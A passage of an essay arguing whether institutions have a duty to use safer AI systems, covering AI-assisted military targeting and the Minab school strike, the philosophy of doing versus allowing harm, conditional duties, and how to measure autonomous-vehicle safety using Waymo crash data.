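The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) disagrees with much of this. Its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (October 2025) describes how such a weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that fits a general target profile, such as the shape or heat of a type of military vehicle. The ICRC reissued the paper in March 2026 with a summary stating that the user therefore does not know in advance who or what the weapon will hit, or exactly when and where.

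The Red Cross holds that people must judge whether an attack is lawful and cannot hand that judgement to a machine. Since the users of an autonomous weapon can't judge each strike as it happens, they must establish beforehand that every strike it might make would be lawful, wherever and whenever it is active. They can do this only by tightly limiting where the weapon operates and what it may attack. If machine learning can change the weapon's behaviour after activation so that users can no longer predict or explain it, the weapon may be indiscriminate by nature, in which case its use is prohibited everywhere.

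The Red Cross wants a treaty that would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and any that target people. The treaty would confine the rest to places without civilians and require effective human supervision. Wood's drone would be illegal under this treaty, so nobody could have a duty to use it. The treaty would also leave very little for a duty to cover, because precautions exist to spare civilians and the remaining autonomous weapons would operate only away from them. Armed forces already use most of their autonomous weapons in this way, against missiles, radars and warships.

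The law professor Eric Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, denies that existing law requires human judgement in selecting targets. He argues that Article 57 prescribes an analysis without requiring a human to carry it out, and that states have never agreed that one must. He borrows Merel Ekelhof's example of a routine kind of attack, in which a fighter pilot bombing in bad weather can't see the target properly and relies on the briefing, the aircraft's computer and the weapon's guidance.

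Jensen is right that the person who releases the weapon need not be the one who judges the target. But in Ekelhof's example people still judged the target, because a targeting cell that included a lawyer had reviewed it before the pilot took off. Jensen's point extends to a machine that selects targets only if software can do the analysis as well as the targeting cell, and he says just that it may do so in future.

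The Red Cross papers do not cover decision-support systems, in which a person still makes the decision. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) covers them and calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. Its reasons are mostly practical. Armed forces are adopting these systems faster than anyone can test them. The people who use them tend to defer to the output (automation bias) and often cannot find out how the software produced it.

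Human Rights Watch also addresses an excuse that commanders are likely to give, which is that they had too little time for more checks. What is feasible depends partly on the time available, so an officer with thirty seconds to approve a target seems to owe fewer checks than one with an hour. But if her side adopted the software in order to attack faster, it caused the shortage of time and cannot use it as an excuse. A hospital is in much the same position if its own decisions left it without trained staff.

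In *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, a statement for the campaign group Article 36, Guyot and Moyes (2026) also want states to halt AI target recommendation until there are rules for it. They object to weighing "imagined benefits for civilians in hypothetical scenarios" against harm people have actually suffered. This is a fair objection to examples like Wood's, which stipulate the benefit. But it doesn't rule out the duty, because a commander who left a tool off despite good evidence that it spared civilians would still be open to blame. A moratorium broad enough to cover tools that warn of civilians near a target would also have the drawback that Schmitt and Thurnher saw in a ban.

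### Hitting the aimpoint and choosing it

Guided bombs are a poor comparison for AI in targeting, mainly because guidance helps a bomb reach its aimpoint, while AI often helps choose the aimpoint. When the aimpoint is wrong, as it was with the Red Cross warehouses in Afghanistan, greater accuracy makes a bomb more likely to destroy the wrong building, which an unguided bomb might have missed.

Suppose a guided bomb kills one civilian on average when planners have chosen a genuine military target, and forty when they have mistaken a school or a block of flats for one. If planners get one target in a hundred wrong, a hundred strikes kill 99 + 40 = 139 civilians. If hurried planners who trust their software get five wrong, a hundred strikes with equally accurate bombs kill 95 + 200 = 295, more than twice as many.

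By the same calculation, if planners now get five targets wrong in every hundred and software could reduce that to one, it would save 156 people, more than a bomb that never harmed anyone near a genuine target would. So AI that catches mistakes could be a more important precaution than a better bomb. Schmitt and Thurnher come close to this view when they discuss verification. They think an attacker must not send an autonomous weapon alone if she can feasibly send a surveillance drone ahead and it would measurably improve the identification of targets. The same reasoning seems to apply to software that does this for a list of targets.

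It is hard to know whether targeting software is safer. After a raid, an air force can usually measure from photographs how far a bomb landed from its aimpoint. To find out whether the aimpoint itself was wrong, it may have to learn who was in the building, and often nobody checks. Human Rights Watch warns that errors in AI targeting can be invisible both to the user at the time and in later reports. A commander therefore has much better grounds for trusting a guided bomb than for trusting targeting software, so it is harder to say that she should have known the software was safer.

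### Fewer deaths per strike but more strikes

A system that chooses targets well and hits them accurately can still increase civilian deaths if it leads to more attacks. The legal scholar Joshua Andresen made this argument about American drones in *Putting Lethal Force on the Table* (2016). Defenders of drones usually compare them with cruise missiles, which are more destructive. Andresen thinks this comparison is false because, in most places where drones strike, a cruise missile attack would be unlawful or politically unacceptable, so without drones there would have been no air strike.

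He adds that drones are slow and easy to shoot down, so armed forces can use them only against enemies without serious air defences. Such enemies live among civilians rather than gather in open country, where they would be easy targets. So although drones do less harm per strike, they are useful mainly where any strike is likely to kill bystanders.

Suppose an air force makes 20 strikes a week, each killing three civilians on average, or 60 a week. It adopts an AI system that picks better moments and smaller weapons, and the average falls to one. With 20 strikes a week, the total would fall to 20 deaths. But the system also finds targets much faster, and the air force starts making 100 strikes a week, which kill 100 civilians. Total deaths have risen by two thirds even though deaths per strike have fallen by the same proportion. The total falls only if the number of strikes grows by a smaller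 factor than deaths per strike shrink. Here deaths per strike fell to a third, so the air force kills more civilians than it did without AI if it makes more than 60 strikes a week.

Lawyers apply Article 57 to one attack at a time, and each of the 100 strikes could satisfy it. Twenty of them would have happened without AI, and using it in those strikes spares 40 people. The other 80 strikes kill 80 people. A commander would be omitting a precaution if she switched the system off for the original 20 strikes, but not if she used it for all 100. If she is at fault in the second case, it is for making the extra strikes. But if the defence ministry deciding whether to adopt the system can foresee all 100 strikes, it can't defend its decision by citing deaths per strike. It might argue that the extra strikes would save lives by shortening the war, but it would need evidence.

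Andresen's figures are weaker than his argument. Estimates for NATO's mostly crewed bombing in Kosovo run from one civilian killed for every two combatants to one for every 25. For drones in Pakistan between 2004 and 2011, they run from one for every four to one for every 25. He infers that drones are not demonstrably better at sparing civilians, but the ranges are so wide that drones could have been much better or much worse. Ratios like these also cannot show how many strikes there would have been without drones, which his main claim depends on.

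### What happened in Gaza and Iran

Human Rights Watch examined four digital tools that Israeli forces used in Gaza and found that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, which increased the risk to civilians. Not all of Israel's automated military tools use AI. In *Designing Lawful Military AI*, Assaad and Dorsey (2025) cite reports that systems designed to produce many targets contributed to strikes that increased civilian harm, partly because the systems were inaccurate. They think two of the best-known systems, Lavender and Gospel, could in principle pass the legal review that new weapons require. They blame the software less than the army's use of it at a speed and scale that made the law harder to follow.

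No one knows how many deaths in Gaza were due to the software. Working that out would require knowing which targets officers would have chosen without it and how many of those they would have attacked. The evidence still counts strongly against assuming that AI in targeting protects civilians, and it fits the volume objection well. But it does not show what effect the same tools would have had in an army that used them to reduce mistakes rather than to carry out more strikes.

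In the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, US forces reportedly used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which had Anthropic's language model Claude built into it. According to Human Rights Watch, Maven identified priority targets and helped to select munitions, so AI had a part in choosing both the aimpoint and the weapon. Maven began as a tool for analysing video, as Assaad and Dorsey note, and its operators later used it for targeting. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, a Newsweek article of November 2026, says that Maven helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Senior officials have credited AI with much of the campaign's speed and scale. The increase in the volume of strikes is therefore more than hypothetical, though there seem to be no figures showing whether deaths per strike fell.

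On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). At least 123 of the dead were children. Chennamkulath (2026) explains in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* that the site had changed but nobody had adequately updated the military's record of it. As with the warehouses in Afghanistan, the mistake was in the choice of target, and the weapon's accuracy made it deadlier.

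AI's contribution is less clear. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, and that officials involved in an internal Pentagon review listed over-reliance on AI among the causes, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays these findings, but its headline overstates them. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026), Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role Claude had played, if any. The Pentagon had still not published its findings in late November.

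David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes that a human made the final decision. He is probably right, but that leaves open whether AI made the mistake more likely. Maven may have passed on an out-of-date entry that human analysts would also have accepted, in which case the strike might have happened without Maven. Or it may have put the site before an officer with so many other targets to approve that nobody checked this one. AI would have made the mistake more likely only in the second case.

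US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). The case for a duty to use AI is much stronger for checking an old record against a recent image than for producing a thousand targets a day. If American forces had software in February that would have detected the school, and could have run it before the launch, they omitted a feasible precaution. Even without such software, an analyst with an up-to-date satellite image could probably have noticed the school.

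## Whether allowing harm is less wrong than doing it

The people who launched the missiles at the school in Minab killed the children inside. If a software company had withheld a program that would have caught the out-of-date record, it would only have let the children die. Many people think this makes a large moral difference, and if they are right, someone who withholds a safer system has a defence that a bomber lacks. Philosophers call their view the doctrine of doing and allowing, which holds that doing harm is harder to justify than merely allowing it.

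### The case for a difference

The philosopher Philippa Foot, in *Killing and Letting Die*, describes two rescues. In the first, you are driving a jeep to save five people from the rising tide when you hear that someone is in danger elsewhere. You can't save him as well as the five, so you leave him to die. In the second, he is stuck on the narrow road ahead, and you can reach the five only by driving over him. Carrying on leaves one dead and five alive in both cases, but most people would carry on in the first and stop in the second.

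On Foot's account, a death normally comes at the end of a sequence of events, such as a poisoning. Whoever starts the sequence, or keeps it going when it would have stopped, does the harm, while someone who lets it run only allows the harm. This differs slightly from the distinction between acting and not acting, since switching off a respirator is an act but seems to her morally the same as letting the patient die. The difference between doing and allowing matters because it usually takes more to override a person's right to be left alone than their right to help, if they have one. So saving the five can justify failing to rescue the lone man, but not running him over.

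She applies this to side effects too. A manufacturer may not knowingly expose one person to deadly fumes while making a substance that will save many, even though the poisoning is not part of the plan. This example is relevant to anyone who releases a useful but imperfect machine.

Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, defends a version of Foot's view based on rights. He argues that the right to be left alone should be stronger than the right to be helped because, if others could injure you whenever they stood to gain more than you lost, your body would in effect belong to the community. Frances Howard-Snyder replied that this doesn't single out the right to be left alone, since one could just as well give priority to rights over the upper half of the body.

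Woollard (2013), in *If This Is My Body*, tries to fill that gap. A snake has bitten Bob, who will die unless he gets to hospital. A boulder is rolling towards Victor, and Bob could stop it with his car, but then he would not reach the hospital in time. Most people think he may drive on. If the boulder is instead blocking Bob's road, he may not push it aside if it would then roll onto Victor. Woollard argues that a thing is truly yours only if others may not damage it and may not demand its use whenever they need it more. A rule against doing harm protects Victor's body from Bob, and a permission to allow harm protects Bob's body and car from Victor's needs. Neither protection is absolute. For example, she thinks you must drive a heart-attack victim to hospital even if it seriously damages your car.

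Quinn's view limits how far the distinction between doing and allowing harm can excuse someone who withholds a safer system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains that he takes the doctrine to be about what it takes to justify harm, not how bad unjustified harm is. The police need less justification to enter your home than your neighbours do, but if they break in without any, that is if anything worse. Similarly, letting someone die may take less justification than killing them, yet letting them die for no good reason may be just as bad.

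### Three attacks

Rachels (1975), in *Active and Passive Euthanasia*, uses two cases to argue against the doctrine that allowing harm is less wrong than doing it. Smith drowns his six-year-old cousin in the bath for an inheritance. Jones goes into the bathroom to do the same, but his cousin slips, hits his head and lies face down in the water. Jones stands by, ready to push him under if necessary, while the boy drowns. Rachels thinks that Jones behaved no better than Smith, so letting die is in itself no better than killing.

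Foot accepts the verdict on Jones but not the conclusion Rachels draws from it. Jones owed the child help and had no excuse for withholding it, so he acted as badly as Smith. In the jeep cases there is a good excuse for not helping, but it does not permit running a man over. Shelly Kagan, who himself rejects the doctrine, also finds a gap in the argument. Rachels has to assume that each feature of an act adds the same amount of wrongness wherever it appears, and that assumption may be false.

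Bennett (1980), in *Morality and Consequences*, compares two cases in which a vehicle goes over a cliff. In the first, John pushes it. In the second, it is already rolling and he does not put a rock in its way. Only a few of the ways John could have moved his body would have set the vehicle going in the first case, and only a few would have stopped it in the second. Bennett thinks this is the real difference between doing and allowing, and that it doesn't matter morally, because nobody is less to blame for a disaster just because most of the alternatives would also have led to it. He suggests that people think killing is worse than letting someone die because it is usually easier to avoid killing someone than to save someone.

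Howard-Snyder replies with the case of an assassin who shoots Victor while a second assassin waits across the street, ready to shoot if the first hesitates. Most of the other things the first assassin could have done would also have left Victor dead, so Bennett's test classes the shooting with letting someone die, which can't be right. Bennett may have shown only that his own distinction is unimportant.

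Kagan (1989), in *The limits of morality*, argues more generally that nobody can give a coherent defence of a special rule against harming. One test for whether an agent did harm or merely allowed it is whether the harm would have happened if the agent had never existed. Kagan imagines a king who refuses food to his younger brother, who has squandered his inheritance and starves. Without the king, the brother would have inherited the throne and lived, so by this test the king killed his brother, although he plainly only let him die. If the test is instead whether the harm would have happened had the agent reacted differently, then refusing to save a drowning person also counts as killing them, and the distinction between doing and allowing harm disappears.

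Foot and Woollard avoid the problem these examples raise because they ask which events led to the death, not what would have happened otherwise. But Woollard has to bring in ownership. She says Bob allows Victor's death if he moves his own car out of the boulder's path, but causes it if he moves Victor's car. A critic who shares Kagan's view could fairly complain that she has put a moral judgement into what was meant to be a description.

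None of the three objections explains away the jeep case, but they show that "I only let it happen" is no defence by itself. It helps excuse someone who had a good reason for not acting, such as a heavy burden or a danger to other people, but not a hospital director who leaves a life-saving tool switched off to spite the vendor.

### Where an omitted precaution falls

The commander who keeps her guided bombs in store and drops sixty unguided ones on the headquarters kills thirty people. The guided bombs would have killed two. By Foot's test she killed all thirty, even if she says she merely failed to use a better bomb, because her bombs began every sequence of events that ended in a death. Leaving the guided bombs in store is part of how she killed them, much as driving without headlights can be part of how a motorist runs someone over.

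Her choice resembles that of the driver in another of Foot's examples, whose runaway tram will hit five people unless he steers it onto a track with one. He kills somebody either way, so the rule against killing gives him no reason to prefer the five deaths, and he should steer towards the one. The commander has an option the driver lacks, which is not to bomb at all.

Suppose a taxi firm's cars kill four pedestrians a year with human drivers and would kill one with an automated system that the firm could install. The firm may object that its drivers do the killing. Quinn answers a similar objection with an example in which you are on a train and could stop it before it hits someone tied to the track, but you don't, because you want to reach your destination. Quinn says you kill that person without doing anything, since the train is acting for you. The taxis are likewise on the road to earn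 the firm's fares. Nor can the firm object that the one pedestrian hit by an automated car might have been safe with a human driver, since the same is true of the man on the other track in the tram driver case, who would have been safe if the driver hadn't turned.

A laboratory that has built such a driving system but runs no taxis is more like a bystander who can switch the tram onto the other track. If it does nothing, it lets people die, and if it releases the system, the system will kill someone. Many people think the bystander may turn the tram to save five people, even though this kills one. But Frances Kamm points out that if there were five people on each track, the bystander would have to leave the switch alone. By the same reasoning, a laboratory should not release a system that would kill as many people as it saved, while the taxi firm could use either system. The laboratory needs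 a clear gain in lives saved, though Kamm's example doesn't show how large.

Foot would ask whether the release diverts an existing danger, as the switch does, or creates a new one, as the fumes do. Traffic was already dangerous, but an automated car will make mistakes that no human driver would, so it may be more useful to ask whose risk goes up. Charlotte Unruh, responding to a different problem for the doctrine, thinks it matters whether an act raises anyone's risk of harm in advance. If every pedestrian is less likely to die once the system is on the road, the laboratory has not sacrificed anyone in particular, and every pedestrian had reason to want it released. *Shouldn't it matter to the victim?* objects to the doctrine because the difference between doing and allowing harm doesn't matter to potential victims in the right way. That objection is persuasive when they all gain. But if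 the system were safer overall and worse at noticing wheelchairs, people in wheelchairs could object as the person breathing the fumes could.

Ruth Dale's hospital falls between the taxi firm and the laboratory. By missing her cancer, it allowed the disease to progress. But if she noticed a change in her breast in May and did nothing because her March result was clear, the hospital also took away her means of protecting herself, which is closer to driving off in Victor's car. The answer is clearer for radiotherapy. If the hospital treats a patient without using an available program that would keep the beam off healthy tissue, it damages that tissue itself and is in the same position as the commander.

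The laboratory across the road that built the mammogram tool only allows her death by keeping the tool unreleased. On Woollard's view, this is because the laboratory owns the tool. Woollard also considers someone whose bank account has been paying interest to a poor village for over a year, so that the villagers depend on it for food. If he takes the money back, she thinks, he merely allows them to starve, because it was his. By the same reasoning, a laboratory that cut off a tool hospitals had been renting for a year would only allow the resulting harm. It is hard to believe that ownership settles whether someone does harm or only allows it, since the villagers may have given up other ways of feeding themselves, and a hospital may have let its second readers go. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Woollard has since argued that applying the distinction to people who design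 and use machines depends partly on conventions that don't exist yet.

### Free not to help, but not free to help badly

The rule about guided bombs is a conditional duty because it applies to the commander only if she chooses to attack. Philosophers have studied such duties mostly in rescue cases, where they produce a puzzle.

In 2017, Joe Horton described a puzzle he called the all or nothing problem. Two children are about to die. You can do nothing, save one and lose both your arms, or save both and lose both your arms. Because the sacrifice is so great, you may do nothing. But it would be wrong to save only one, because saving the other as well requires no further sacrifice. It then seems to follow that if you are not going to save both, you ought to save neither. This is hard to accept, because it means that someone willing to save only one child ought to let both die.

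The trouble comes from the rule that if one option is permissible and another is wrong, you ought to choose the permissible one over the wrong one. Horton keeps the rule but denies that everyone may do nothing. Someone willing to give up their arms to save one child can't use that loss as an excuse, so they have to save both. Pummer (2019), in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*, rejects the rule instead. He finds it odd that, on Horton's view, a person who would never make the sacrifice has less of a duty than one who would. He says that if you are not going to save both children, you are permitted to save just one. Saving only one is still wrong, because you could have saved both, but you have no duty to save neither instead.

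Pummer accepts that the rule gives the right answer in some cases. For example, someone who is not going to say something nice should say nothing. The guided-bomb rule usually works the same way. If the commander refuses to use her guided bombs on the headquarters, she should leave it alone, because the people in the flats are better off with no raid than with an unguided one. The rule is meant to reward inaction, and it goes wrong only when the attack would itself protect people. If the headquarters were directing the shelling of a besieged city, calling off the raid to avoid breaking the rule could lead to far more deaths than it prevented.

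The perverse result is much more common when the activity is beneficial. Suppose a charity opens a free breast-screening clinic in a country that has none. Nobody would have blamed it for spending the money on something else. The clinic screens 20,000 women a year and has the AI tool, but the staff don't switch it on. If the detection rates in the MASAI trial held there, the clinic would find about 100 cancers a year without the tool and 128 with it. A rule that blames the charity for missing the other 28, but not for closing the clinic, gives it a reason to close. On Pummer's view, a charity that is not going to use the tool may still screen without it. It is at fault for the 28 cancers it could have found, but it has not done worse than a charity that never opened a clinic.

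The puzzle also depends on the second rescue requiring no further sacrifice. As Gordon-Solmon (2020) notes, the rescuer's interest in keeping her arms is all that entitles her to refuse, so once she has given them up she must save both children. If saving the second child also meant losing a leg, she might be entitled to stop at one. Installing an AI tool takes money and training, so a clinic's conditional duty to use it is weaker than Horton's example suggests, unless that burden is small compared with the harm the tool would prevent.

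Philosophers also disagree about how far conditional duties reach. Horton and Pummer (2017), in *Effective altruism for everyone*, propose that it is wrong to make a sacrifice for some good when the same sacrifice would achieve a greater one, though they admit that this is controversial. In *Are we conditionally obligated to be effective altruists?*, Sinclair (2018) objects that such arguments rely on the assumption that people must do the most good they can unless the sacrifice required excuses them. If he is right, the charity may have more freedom to choose how it helps. The commander would gain no such freedom, because the people in the flats have a claim not to be killed, whether or not she has a duty to do good.

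### What can give a bystander a duty

People often have a reason to help but aren't to blame if they don't. Woollard's example, in 3:16 AM's *On Doing and Allowing Harm*, is running a marathon for a life-saving charity. She has a reason to run, but nobody can justly blame her for staying at home. Similarly, a laboratory that has built a useful tool may have a reason to deploy it without being to blame if it doesn't, unless some further fact makes it blameworthy.

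This can change when helping is easy. In 1972 Peter Singer gave the example of a passer-by who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond. Nearly everyone thinks the passer-by must wade in, even if it ruins their clothes, although the common law generally doesn't require it. If a technician at the laboratory had Ruth Dale's scan on her screen and could run the tool on it in a minute, she would be in the passer-by's position. Releasing the tool to every hospital in the country would be harder, since it could take months of work. But it would also help many more people, and it doesn't seem to matter that nobody knows their names. A review of *The Rules of Rescue* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes Pummer's comparison between spending $6,000 to pull one person from a pond and giving it to a malaria charity that saves a life for every $3,000. Other things being equal, he thinks you must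 save the two distant people.

How much anyone must sacrifice to prevent harm is unclear. A post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics says that you must give up an hour to save a life, but that the limit is extremely difficult to specify. It also says that those who have more can be required to give more. By that standard, "it would have cost us something" is a poor excuse for a very rich company.

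A role can create a duty to help where the ease of helping would not. Bennett remarks that when a houseplant dies of thirst, whether we say someone killed it depends largely on whose job it was to water it. He takes this as a reason not to build a moral theory on the word "kill", but it also fairly describes how people assign blame. Rachels's doctor, who lets a patient die of a routinely curable illness, is to blame for the death and can't plead that he did nothing. Promises can create duties too. Foot counts them among the sources of a right to goods or services, though an emergency can override them. If the laboratory promised a hospital the tool by January, and the hospital turned down a rival product as a result, failing to deliver it lets the hospital's patients down in a way that it would not have without the promise.

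Having created the danger is a stronger ground than either. Suppose you poisoned a teapot this morning, and one man will drink from it this afternoon. If you can either warn him or save five strangers from drowning, Jason Hanna thinks you have to warn him, although you would normally save the five. But this duty is weaker than the duty not to kill. You may not drive over an innocent person on the way to deliver the warning, even if five people are about to drink the tea. A developer whose model is already giving dangerous advice, and who has a corrected version ready, is much more like the poisoner than like a passer-by who did not create the danger.

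It also matters whether anyone else could help. If five laboratories have equally good tools, a patient loses little when one of them withholds its tool, but if only one laboratory has the tool, she loses the whole benefit. The Philosophers' Magazine observes that no one person could have pulled the boys out of the flooded cave in Thailand, so any duty to rescue them had to fall on some organisation. Releasing a medical AI system usually takes an organisation too. But being the only one able to help does not create a duty to do so however great the sacrifice. The rescuer in Horton's example is the only person who can save the children, and she may still refuse because she would lose her arms.

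### Someone who never looked at the evidence

Ignorance excuses omissions far more often than it excuses acts. In *Positive and Negative Relevance*, Bennett considers the objection that this excuse is available for a million omissions for every one act. People usually notice when they push something off a cliff, but at any moment there are countless harms they could prevent if they knew about them. Most people who don't know that a safer system exists are therefore innocent, though it is harder to judge those who should have found out.

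A hospital's medical director is supposed to read the trial reports she receives. One director might leave a report unopened because she suspects its results would oblige her to spend money. Even Zimmerman and Rosen, who argue that people are often not to blame for their ignorance, could blame her, provided she knew at the time that she ought to read it.

A second director might leave the report unread because she cares so little about the patients that it never occurs to her that she ought to read it. Zimmerman and Rosen would have to excuse her unless she had knowingly done wrong at some earlier point. This is hard to accept, because it means that people are safer from blame the less they care. The alternative is to blame people for their indifference. *You Just Didn't Care Enough* (Gunnemyr and Touborg, 2023) discusses blame for omissions in terms of quality of will, roughly how much proper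 concern a person has for others. This approach accounts for the second director much better.

It works less well for a third person, who cares a great deal but has two hundred reports on her desk and has spent the month covering for absent staff. If anyone is at fault for her ignorance, it is probably whoever ran the hospital in a way that left nobody time to read the reports.

No director can read everything, so how hard she has to look depends on what she can expect to find. Suppose reading a report takes an evening, and she thinks there is one chance in ten that it describes a tool that would find 28 more cancers a year. The expected gain from reading it is then 2.8 more cancers found a year, which makes reading it an easy rescue. If it were a brochure with one chance in ten thousand of describing such a tool, the expected gain would be 0.0028, and she could reasonably throw it away.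 She could easily tell a report of a trial of 100,000 women from a brochure.

A director who never opened the envelope is still not to blame for Ruth Dale's death if the results available in March were too weak to justify switching on the tool, because a director who studied them carefully would also have left it off.

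## How to tell whether an AI system is really safer

A careful director needs to know how strong the evidence for the mammogram tool is before she can decide whether to switch it on. Evidence that a system is safer has to compare it with the baseline on the same task under the same conditions, count the same harms for both, and cover enough use that chance can't explain the difference. It should also show who is still harmed, because total harm can fall while harm to one group rises.

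Safety comparisons can easily mix counts of different things. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divides recorded incidents with self-driving cars by the miles such cars drove, which gives 1.67 incidents per million miles. For ordinary American drivers, the police record about 2.1 crashes per million miles. It is hard to conclude anything from the slightly lower rate for self-driving cars, because the incidents include near misses and software faults that nobody would report to the police, and they come from several jurisdictions, while the miles come only from California. The paper itself advises caution about the comparison.

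### How many miles it takes to show a low death rate

Deaths matter most, but they are the hardest harm to measure because they are rare. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to be driven to establish their safety in terms of deaths.

Suppose human drivers cause r deaths per mile, and that deaths happen independently at a steady rate. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a chance of e^(−rn) of driving n miles without a death. If a fleet drives enough miles without a death that this chance falls to 5%, one can say with 95% confidence that its death rate is below the human one. Setting e^(−rn) = 0.05 gives n = −ln(0.05)/r, so the fleet would need to drive about 3/r miles without a death.

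*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that American roads had 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2022, and that the rate has been between 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014. At the 2022 rate, a fleet would have to drive about 224 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers. Kalra and Paddock used a rate of 1.09 and got 275 million miles. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than twelve years to cover that distance.

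A fleet twice as safe as human drivers would probably fail this test, because it would have only a 22% chance of covering the 224 million miles without a death. After one death, the requirement rises to 4.74/r, or about 354 million miles, and after two, to about 470 million.

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has driven much further than seemed likely in 2016. By the end of June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, according to Waymo, about 100 million of them in the previous six months. The total would be enough to show a death rate below the 2022 rate if there had been no deaths, but not if there had been one.

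It therefore matters which deaths count as the fleet's, and the answer isn't obvious. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026) reports a crash in Dallas that August in which a car hit a man, who then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane. Few people would blame the Waymo, but if statisticians count every human-driven car involved in a fatal crash, they have to count the Waymo too.

The comparison also depends on how human drivers' crashes are counted. In 2022 American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, so the rate per million miles was 1.9 counting crashes and 3.3 counting vehicles. A company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so its rate should be compared with the second figure. Using the first would make its cars look much worse than they are. The national death rate also includes freeways and country roads, where Waymo has driven little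 or not at all. Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles to tell whether its cars are involved in fewer deaths.

### Waymo's record on injuries

Less severe crashes are common enough to allow a comparison. Waymo compares its cars with all human drivers of passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways and giving more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It counts crashes regardless of fault. Up to June 2026, its cars were in about 183 crashes in which anyone was hurt, while average drivers would have had about 1,024. That is 82% fewer, with a 95% interval of about 79% to 85%. Its cars were in about three crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, compared with an expected 58. That is 95% fewer, but the interval is wider, about 85% to 99%, because there were so few of these crashes.

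The reduction varies a good deal between types of crash.

| Crashes with any injury, to June 2026 | Expected from average drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
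| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

People outside the cars have gained at least as much as most passengers, which matters because they never chose to ride in one. Nearly half of the remaining injury crashes are rear-end collisions. In most of these, the other driver probably runs into the Waymo, since an independent study reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that driverless cars rear-ended others 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often.

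A company's figures about its own product deserve some suspicion. Waymo's most debatable step is to increase the human injury figure to account for the 32% of injury crashes that drivers are thought not to report. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes only falls from 82% to about 74%.

The independent study, by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American nonprofit, is also reassuring. It examined about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers removed duplicate reports and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 64 such crashes, 68% fewer than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. With a count of 64, the uncertainty interval for that reduction is roughly 59% to 75%, before allowing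 for mistakes in sorting the reports. There were 81% fewer injury crashes, almost exactly Waymo's own figure.

The reduction varied by city, from 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles to only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, the cars did 4% worse, though the sample was small. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistency in which crashes count as police-reportable. That would help explain why Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes there, although the two studies also cover different years and kinds of crash.

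IIHS criticized the data more harshly than the cars. Companies must report crashes to the federal regulator but not miles, and only Waymo publishes its driverless miles, so outsiders can't calculate how often the other companies' cars crash. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which covers every company but can't show whether any of them crashes less often than people do. The good results are about Waymo, so a city that relied on them to let in another company's cars would be using evidence about a different system.

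### Faults that the averages hide

American drivers must stop when a school bus is letting children on or off. In 2025 Waymo found a software fault that could make its cars slow down or stop for a bus and then drive past it. The company updated the software on 17 November and said it believed its cars were now better than human drivers in this situation. But the Austin school district reported five more incidents that month after Waymo had made changes, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). In December the company recalled 3,067 vehicles, which for a driverless car usually means another software update. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Phil Koopman concluded that this had not fully solved the problem either.

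The fault can involve people as well as software. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes an empty Waymo that stopped correctly for a bus in Austin on 12 January. The car sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past while children were boarding. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

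None of this shows up in the crash statistics, because nobody was hit, but it could still be a serious danger to children. To find out whether Waymo's cars are worse than human drivers here, we would need to know how often each meets a stopped bus and how often each drives past it. The five drivers' poor behaviour suggests that the human baseline may not be high. But the regulator still has reason to worry about the fault. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the regulator opened a new inquiry in November 2026 and that most of the violations had happened after the fix.

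The 82% reduction shows that the cars are safer overall on these streets. A parent in Austin can accept that figure and still have a good case for keeping them away from schools at pick-up time, since that restriction would give up very little of the benefit.

### Breast screening and the MASAI trial

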